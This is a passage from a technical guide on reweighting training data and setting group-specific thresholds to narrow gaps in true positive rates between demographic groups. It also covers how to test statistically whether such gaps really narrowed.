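| Violent crime by community, race | 36.9 | 37.2 | 22.4 | 81.0% → 74.4% |
| Use of medical care, race | 20.3 | 24.6 | 9.8 | 85.2% → 78.5% |

Cell weighting narrowed the gap on six datasets, while group weighting widened it on four. The exception for cell weighting was German credit, which has only 1,000 people, so a few examples with large weights may have distorted the model. Accuracy fell by as much as 13.6 points. The comparison didn't include class weights, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from balancing the classes.

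When a model ranks one group's members less accurately, it needs to separate positives from negatives better within that group. For this purpose, Sulaiman, Mahmoud and Roy (2025), in *Advancing Equal Opportunity Fairness and Group Robustness through Group-Level Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning*, designed a loss that penalises the network whenever a positive's score doesn't exceed a negative's by a set margin, over all pairs and again over pairs within each group.

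The method reportedly made TPRs more equal, but on CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, overall AUC fell from 0.858 to 0.844. The Brier score rose from 0.148 to 0.335, worse than the 0.25 from giving every photograph a score of 0.5. Recalibrating the scores reduced the Brier score to 0.204. Anyone who needs usable probabilities would have to weigh their lower accuracy against the smaller TPR gap.

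### Narrowing a gap by missing more cases

A gap can close because the classifier improves for the worse-off group or because it gets worse for the other one. Ionescu and colleagues measured how much each change contributes under Kamiran and Calders' weights. They simulated six conditions, in which group A made up 20% or 50% of the people and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, compared with 10% in group B. For each condition, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people. They trained six classifiers on each dataset, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and tested them on held-out people.

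The weights had almost no effect when the base rates were equal. When they differed, the result depended on which group was small. These are the results for logistic regression when A was 20% of the population:

| Group A's base rate | Gap in false negative rate | Change in A's false negative rate | Change in B's | Share of the narrowing from missing more cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15.8 → 2.6 points | −11.2 points | +2.0 points | 15% |
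| 13.5% | 10.3 → 2.1 points | +6.1 points | −2.1 points | 74% |

In the first row, the weights mostly had the effect their users want, since the classifier missed far fewer of the minority's cases. In the second row, it missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, which is 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. With equal-sized groups, 42% of the narrowing of the gap came from missing more cases.

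The weights mainly moved missed cases from group B to group A. By these figures, a population of 10,000 with the mix in the second row would have about 16 more missed cases in A and 17 fewer in B. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for all six classifiers, so it did not reveal this shift.

Ionescu and colleagues explain the pattern with the log-odds. For a logistic regression that includes the group, the weights add this amount to the predicted log-odds of everyone in a group:

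log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

Scores therefore fall for a group with an above-average base rate and rise for a group with a below-average one. The smaller group gets the larger shift because the overall base rate, an average over everyone, is closer to the larger group's. In these simulations, the group with the higher base rate had a shift of −0.26 when it was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority. The formula is exact only for large samples and a correctly specified model without regularisation, but in all six classifiers the harm was greater for a minority than for a majority.

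The harm from a shift depends on both its size and the share of a group's positives near the threshold. With equal-sized groups, similar shifts raised the false negative rate by 3.6 points in one condition and 5.3 in another because the groups' shares differed.

The decision tree was an exception in another way when the minority had the higher base rate. The unweighted tree had almost no gap (0.3 points in A's favor), and the weights created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The weights depend only on the counts in the training data, so they lowered the minority's scores even though there was almost no gap to correct. It is therefore important to measure the gap before choosing weights to close it.

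These simulations used accurate labels. Ionescu and colleagues point out that the conclusion changes if the records miss many of a group's cases, as in their example of postpartum depression. The weights then raise the group's scores, which may partly correct for the missing cases. Kamiran and Calders had a similar situation in mind, such as hiring records from employers who favoured white men. Their weights are easier to justify when the difference in base rates comes from biased records than when it is real.

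### Models that don't have the group as an input

Many models don't take race or sex as an input, so weights can't shift each group's scores separately. Ma and colleagues analyse this case and show how unequal base rates and unequal group sizes can each create a gap in true positive rates.

Suppose B has the lower base rate. Adding weight to its positives until its base rate matches A's raises the log-odds of a person with features x by

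log(1 + (OR − 1) × share of B among the positives with features x)

OR, the ratio of the two groups' odds of being positive, is 4.75 for base rates of 20% and 5%. If all the positives with certain features belong to B, the log-odds for those features rise by log 4.75 = 1.56. They rise by 1.06 if half of those positives belong to B, and by zero if none do. The weights therefore help B most where its positives have different features from A's. Members of A who share the features of B's positives get the same increase as members of B.

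Group size matters when the same features relate to the label differently in the two groups. The model mainly fits the larger group, so it can misclassify people in the smaller one even if the base rates are equal. In a simulation with 6,000 people and equal base rates, Ma and colleagues reduced group B from 3,000 people to 60, and the TPR gap generally grew while the model's overall performance stayed fairly stable.

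Giving more weight to group B raises the score for a set of features only if members of B with those features are more likely to be positive than members of A with the same features. This is often untrue when B has a lower base rate, and group weighting can then lower the scores of B's positives. In CelebA, for example, extra weight for men goes almost entirely to men who aren't blond. This may be one reason group weighting widened the gap on several datasets in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

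Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested group weighting in simulations and on hospital records. In the simulations, group weighting improved AUC for an under-represented group when the features related differently to the outcome in each group, but only added noise when the relationship was the same.

They then predicted which heart failure patients would die in hospital. They used race and ethnicity to set the weights but not as model inputs. For logistic regression trained on records from a Boston hospital and tested at Stanford, the weights raised some groups' TPR by up to 3 points at a threshold of 0.5. The gain disappeared when the team chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training data. For a random forest trained on Stanford's own records, group weighting raised some groups' precision and TPR by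 up to 15 points. The results therefore depend on the model and the data as well as the threshold.

### Weights chosen under a limit on accuracy

Balancing all the cells removes both kinds of imbalance and the class imbalance. Ma and colleagues' proof that this narrows the TPR gap assumes the boundary condition described earlier. It also assumes that B has the lower base rate, that A's base rate is at most 50%, and that A is still the larger group after the base rates are made equal. Even then, some of the gap can remain.

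Equal weights are therefore only one candidate. Ma and colleagues propose a search for better ones that keeps accuracy within a chosen limit. It works as follows:

1. Start with the original data and measure the TPR gap and error rate by cross-validation.
2. Try adding or removing a fixed amount of extra data in one cell at a time.
3. Discard any change that raises the error rate above the limit, such as 1 point more than the original model's.
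4. Keep the remaining change with the smallest TPR gap and repeat until the improvement is too small to matter.

The extra data can be synthetic examples or more weight on the real ones. In the simulation where equal cell weights left a TPR gap of 23.6 points, the weights from this search reduced it to 16.7 points. Accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 73.5% for equal cell weights and 61.9% for the original data. However, the test set had equal numbers in every cell, so these accuracies are simple averages of the four cells' accuracy rates. On data with the population's real mix of cells, balancing could lower accuracy.

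The search needs enough people in every cell for reliable cross-validation. It also minimises only the TPR gap, so the user has to check separately whether the TNR gap grew and whether the better-off group's TPR fell.

### A separate threshold for each group

Another option is to leave the training alone and give each group its own threshold. If an unweighted model is well calibrated and has the group as an input, every row of the first table corresponds to a pair of thresholds:

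| Weights | Threshold, A | Threshold, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By class | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Kamiran and Calders | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Extra weight for B's positives only | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Equal weight for all four cells | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A user can compare all these choices on held-out data without retraining. Kamiran and Calders treat group-specific cut-offs as the theoretical best trade-off between accuracy and the difference in positive predictions between groups. They developed their weights for cases where the classifier is not allowed to use the group at prediction time.

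Changing one group's threshold can also equalise the TPRs when B's positives are harder to recognise, but that group then has more errors of one type. In the earlier example with class weights, lowering B's threshold until its TPR rises from 73% to A's 84% reduces its TNR from 73% to 58%, so 42% of B's negatives are classified as positive. Raising A's threshold instead closes the gap by lowering A's TPR to 73%. This increases A's TNR to 92%, but it misses more of A's positives and finds no more of B's.

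The objection to closing gaps by making results worse for one group is strongest when a missed case does serious harm. For example, nobody in B benefits if the classifier misses more tumours in A. The objection is weaker when the classifier allocates a fixed number of places, because giving more to B means giving fewer to A. A user can prevent such losses by requiring that no group's TPR fall below its level under unweighted training. In the base-rate example, extra weight for B's positives and equal cell weights both meet this requirement, but Kamiran and Calders' weights don't.

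Equal cell weights give A a TPR of 84%, which is lower than the 90% under class weighting but higher than with no weights.

Another objection to separate thresholds, from Corbett-Davies and Goel, is that people with the same risk should receive the same decision. With the pair of thresholds that matches Kamiran and Calders' weights, the classifier would flag a member of B with a 30% risk but not a member of A with a 60% risk. Its positive predictions would be right 84% of the time in A and 53% in B, compared with 77% and 71% without weights. The weights produce the same predictions, so the objection applies to them too, even though the weighted classifier appears to use a threshold of 0.5 for everyone.

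Weights can be combined with separate thresholds for each group. Ma and colleagues trained models on COMPAS data with different weights, then chose a threshold for each sex under a limit on the TPR gap. Their adaptive method generally performed better than equal cell weights at the same limit, and equal cell weights sometimes performed worse than no weights. An unweighted model is therefore worth including in the comparison for anyone who plans to use separate thresholds.

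### Group labels, legal limits and small cells

The options differ in what information they require and when:

| Option | Group labels in the training data | Group known for each new person | Where small numbers cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | No | No | Examples of the rare label |
| Group weights | Yes | No | Members of the smallest group |
| Weights by group and label | Yes | Only if the model has the group as an input | Examples in the smallest cell |
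| Group-specific thresholds | No, only in held-out data | Yes | Held-out positives and negatives in each group |

The law may rule out some of these options. Kamiran and Calders cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex or age, and a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men. Separate thresholds are the most likely to conflict with such rules because they use the group in each decision. Weights can use the group in training only, but they may still be unlawful. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act also covers characteristics that generally belong to one sex, so removing sex from the inputs may not be enough. The rules depend on the country and the use, and may have changed since 2011, so this choice needs current legal advice.

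Small cells limit every method that uses both group and label. The Boston records in Kumar and Rose's study include 45 hospital stays by Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, about 6 of which ended in death. Group weighting makes each of these stays count 658 times as much as a White patient's, and cell weighting would make the result depend even more on those deaths. Merging groups can help if their members are similar enough, and capping the weights limits how much a few records can affect the result, but neither makes up for the lack of data.

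The minibatch problem described earlier for rare labels is more severe for rare combinations of label and group (cells). Blond men are 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so a third of random batches of 128 contain none. Computing the weights from the whole dataset or sampling each cell equally avoids losing the missing cell's weight, though the network can still memorise the smallest cell during long training.

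When the group is available for each decision and the law allows its use, separate thresholds on an unweighted model are the best place to start. They are easy to change, and you can see directly which group gains and which loses. When the group isn't available for each decision, weights by group and label are the closest substitute. Of these, FairBalance or equal cell weights are more suitable than Kamiran and Calders' weights if positives are also too rare overall. Class weights alone make sense when nobody has recorded the groups, or when finding more positives matters more than reducing the gap.

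## Testing whether the weights narrowed the gap

A different threshold, another random seed or the results for a few people in a small group can also narrow the gap, so a smaller gap after weighting doesn't prove that the weights helped. A fair test needs more than one model of each kind, weighted and unweighted, and a measure of how much the gap varies by chance.

### The models to compare

The comparison needs four sets of results, and a fifth if the weights come from minibatch counts:

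| Model | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.5 | The starting point |
| Class weights from the whole dataset | 0.5 | The total effect of the weights |
| The same unweighted model (the control) | Lowered until its overall TPR matches the class-weighted model's | The effect of the threshold shift alone |
| Cell weights | 0.5 | The effect of using group labels in training |
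| Class weights from each minibatch | 0.5 | The effect of counting labels batch by batch |

The steps are:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of groups and labels. Compute the weights from the training set only.
2. Train every method on the same split with the same list of seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.
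3. Try the same number of settings for each method, and choose the settings and stopping point by the same rule. This works best with group labels in the validation data.
4. For each seed, set the control's threshold on the validation data.
5. Run every model on the test set and count the right and wrong predictions in each cell.

Testing whether the weights narrowed the gap takes more than one seed, because gaps vary much more between runs than overall performance does. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times on US income data. The average of its gaps in true positive rate and true negative rate varied far more than its F-score, mostly because of the order of the training examples. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition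 model with six seeds. Its word error rate varied by 4.7 points on Black speakers, the worst-served group, compared with only 0.04 points on recordings like those in training.

If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the 95% margin of error on its average is about 7.5 points with three seeds, 3.7 with five and 2.1 with ten. Five seeds is therefore a sensible minimum.

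It also helps to count the runs in which the gap narrowed. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested two corrections in 48 runs on synthetic patient data. Separate thresholds for each group narrowed the gap in all 48. Recalibrating the scores by group narrowed it in only 19, with an average effect close to zero.

### A control with the same true positive rate

Class weights mostly act like a lower threshold, so the control measures how much of the change comes from lowering the threshold alone. Choosing the control's threshold to match the overall TPR is safer than setting it to w₀/(w₀ + w₁), which assumes calibrated scores. The threshold should be chosen on validation data. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) notes that scikit-learn's documentation warns against choosing it on the data used to fit the model.

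The control splits the change in the gap into two parts:

change in gap = (control's gap − unweighted gap) + (class-weighted gap − control's gap)

In the earlier example with base rates of 20% and 5%, class weights narrowed the TPR gap from 30 to 21 points. The control's gap is also 21 points, so the threshold explains the whole change. If a real network's gap fell to 15 points while the control's was still 21, the other 6 points would come from the weights' effect on training. A higher TNR than the control's would also suggest that the weights improved the model itself.

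With plenty of data and a flexible model, the two should hardly differ. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, found that weighting did better on some synthetic data, where the probability of a positive had an isolated peak and the models had limited complexity.

Comparisons at different thresholds can also exaggerate harm. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested separate thresholds chosen to satisfy equalized odds on US census data. The thresholds reduced the lowest accuracy among combinations of race and sex by 13.3 points, but reduced the lowest balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points.

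If decisions may use group membership, another useful baseline is the unweighted model with a separate threshold for each group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on tabular data and compared the accuracy of fairness methods at the same remaining gap. Setting separate thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried.

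### Who gained and who lost

The results should include TPR and TNR for every group, before and after weighting. A narrower TPR gap then splits into two parts:

narrowing = rise in the worse group's TPR + fall in the better group's TPR

Ionescu and colleagues divide the better group's loss by the total narrowing, which is how they arrived at the 74% in the previous section.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, provide figures for a worked example. They tested Kamiran and Calders' weights on 32 combinations of dataset, group and model, with 20 runs each. The positive label was the desirable outcome, such as good credit. These are the average rates:

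| | Unweighted | Weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, privileged group | 70.4% | 64.6% | −5.8 points |
| TPR, unprivileged group | 60.5% | 66.1% | +5.6 points |
| TNR, privileged group | 66.6% | 70.9% | +4.3 points |
| TNR, unprivileged group | 77.1% | 73.3% | −3.8 points |

The difference in TPR went from 9.9 points in favour of the privileged group to 1.5 points in favour of the unprivileged group, a change of 11.4 points. The fall in the privileged group's TPR accounts for 5.8 of those points, or 51%. The calculation has to keep the sign of the gap because the gap reversed direction. Dividing by the 8.4-point fall in its absolute size would give 69%. The split also varies between tasks, since the weights significantly lowered the privileged group's TPR in 20 of the 32 tasks and raised the other group's in 18.

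Class weights usually raise both TPRs, so their cost is more likely to appear in the TNRs.

A gap can also close without any group doing better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term levelling down for taking something from the better-off group with no direct benefit to the worse-off one. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers lowered performance in every group, most of all in the best-served groups.

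### Why small groups mislead

Only positives count towards TPR, so a large group can still have a very uncertain TPR. The 95% margin of error on a TPR gap is about

1.96 × √( TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A) / P_A + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B) / P_B )

where P_A and P_B are the numbers of positives in the test set. With 100 positives in each group and TPRs near 70%, the margin is about 13 points. A measured gap of 10 points is then compatible with no gap at all or with one of 23 points.

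The last column of the next table uses a formula from Roy and colleagues for the smallest true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

| Positives in each group | 95% margin of error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±25 points | 36 points |
| 50 | ±18 points | 26 points |
| 100 | ±13 points | 18 points |
| 400 | ±6 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | ±4 points | 6 points |

At a base rate of 5%, a group needs 2,000 people in the test set to have 100 positives. Adding people to the larger group does little to reduce the margin of error, which is still 9 points with 1,000 positives in group A and 100 in group B.

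TNR gaps can usually be estimated much more precisely than TPR gaps. With 1,900 negatives in each group and TNRs near 95%, the margin of error is only 1.4 points. A test can therefore show clearly that the TNR gap widened without showing whether the TPR gap narrowed.

Real evaluations often have too few positives. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* estimates that measuring a TPR of 90% to within 5 points takes 139 positives of each sex. One tuberculosis study it examined had 139 positives in total. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a group of 42 people had a TPR of 67%, with an interval from 44% to 88%. The reported rates imply 18 positives in the group, so one more missed positive would lower the TPR by almost 6 points.

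A result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence of equal treatment when a group has few positives. In Roy and colleagues' data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 simulated diseases. But the smallest age group had about 30 positives, too few to reliably detect a gap below 33 points.

For very small groups, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports considerably more accurate performance estimates from a regression that combines information across groups. The regression is an alternative to leaving those groups out or merging them into "other".

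### Intervals for the change in a gap

The two models make predictions for the same people, so their errors overlap, and subtracting one gap from the other removes some of the shared noise. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, and measuring both models on it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses this method to compare a model before and after a change. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) draws separately within each combination of class and group, which keeps the number of positives in each group fixed.

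With several seeds, the procedure is:

```
for b in 1..2000:
    sample = draw people with replacement within each cell
    for each seed s:
        change[s] = gap(weighted[s], sample) - gap(unweighted[s], sample)
    result[b] = average of change over all seeds
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of result
```

Here `gap` is A's TPR minus B's, with its sign. If some patients have several X-rays, the program should draw patients, not images.

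The change in the TPR gap depends only on the positives that the two models classify differently. In the example with base rates of 20% and 5%, the weights change the prediction for 28% of A's positives and 37% of B's. With 100 positives in each group, the 9-point narrowing has a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 17 if the calculation ignores the pairing. Detecting this narrowing 80% of the time would take about 420 positives in each group, which for group B means sampling about 8,400 people at its 5% base rate.

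Pairing helps more when the class-weighted model and the control make nearly the same predictions. If they disagree on 10 of the 100 positives in each group, five in each direction, the margin of error is about 9 points.

A bootstrap interval describes uncertainty from the test sample, not from retraining. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval on their measure of disparity became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. The results should therefore include the change in the gap for each seed as well as the interval.

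The bootstrap also fails in very small cells. If a model finds all eight positives in a group, every resample gives a TPR of 100% and the interval has no width. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for differences in the share of positive predictions that switches to a Bayesian interval when any count falls below 30. Even this test can't detect every disparity. If the classifier predicts negative for 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before predicting negative for all of them is statistically significant.

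### The worst of many groups

Picking the largest gap among many groups exaggerates it. If every group has a true TPR of 70% and 100 positives, the highest and lowest measured TPRs still differ on average by about 5 points with two groups, 11 with five and 14 with ten.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that several common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, and that ordinary bootstrapping doesn't remove it. In 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with identical true performance, none of the ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value of zero. On the Adult income data, the ordinary intervals indicated differences in true positive rate by race and by age, while the corrected intervals included zero.

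The same selection can make weights look effective. The group with the lowest TPR in one run often ranks last partly because of bad luck in training, so its TPR tends to rise in the next run even if the weights do nothing. Medical statisticians call this kind of exaggeration the winner's curse, and *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it for patient subgroups in clinical trials. In Tomar's audit, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed in 58% of the baseline comparisons, which reran the unweighted model with a new seed that also changed the sample of people.

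The simplest remedy is to name the groups before looking at the test results. If the worst group isn't known in advance, auditors can identify it on the validation data and measure its error rate on the test data. Auditors who need to examine every group can use the bootstrap bounds in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), which hold for many overlapping groups at once.

### Symptoms and likely causes

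Changes late in training need particular care because Ganesh and colleagues saw gaps swing widely between consecutive passes through the data long after accuracy had settled. A real decline in the weights' effect should continue over many passes and appear with most seeds. The effect may decline because weights matter less once the classes are easy to separate. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a study of retraining a network's last layer, found that the best class weight shrinks as the separation grows.

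| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The TPR gap shrinks but the TNR gap grows | The shift moves a larger share of one group's negatives over the threshold, often because base rates differ | See whether the control shows the same two changes |
| Both groups' TPRs rise and the gap stays the same | Similar shares of each group's positives were just below the old threshold | Count those shares in the validation scores, and check whether the interval is too wide to rule out a change |
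| The gap shrinks because the better group's TPR falls | Weights by group and label lowered that group's scores | Compare its TPR with unweighted training, and try extra weight for the worse group's positives only |
| The gap is the same as the control's | The weights only shifted the threshold | Use the unweighted model and choose its threshold directly |
| Gains vanish late in training | The network memorises the smallest cell, or fits every example so closely that the weights stop mattering | Plot training and validation accuracy in each cell after every pass, for all seeds |
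| Results depend on the batch size | Small batches often contain no positives, which weakens batch-level weights | Repeat with dataset-level weights and no weights at the same batch sizes; if those results also change, look at the learning rate |
| The gap shrinks with some seeds and grows with others | The effect is small compared with the variation between runs | Add seeds, and report the average change and its spread |
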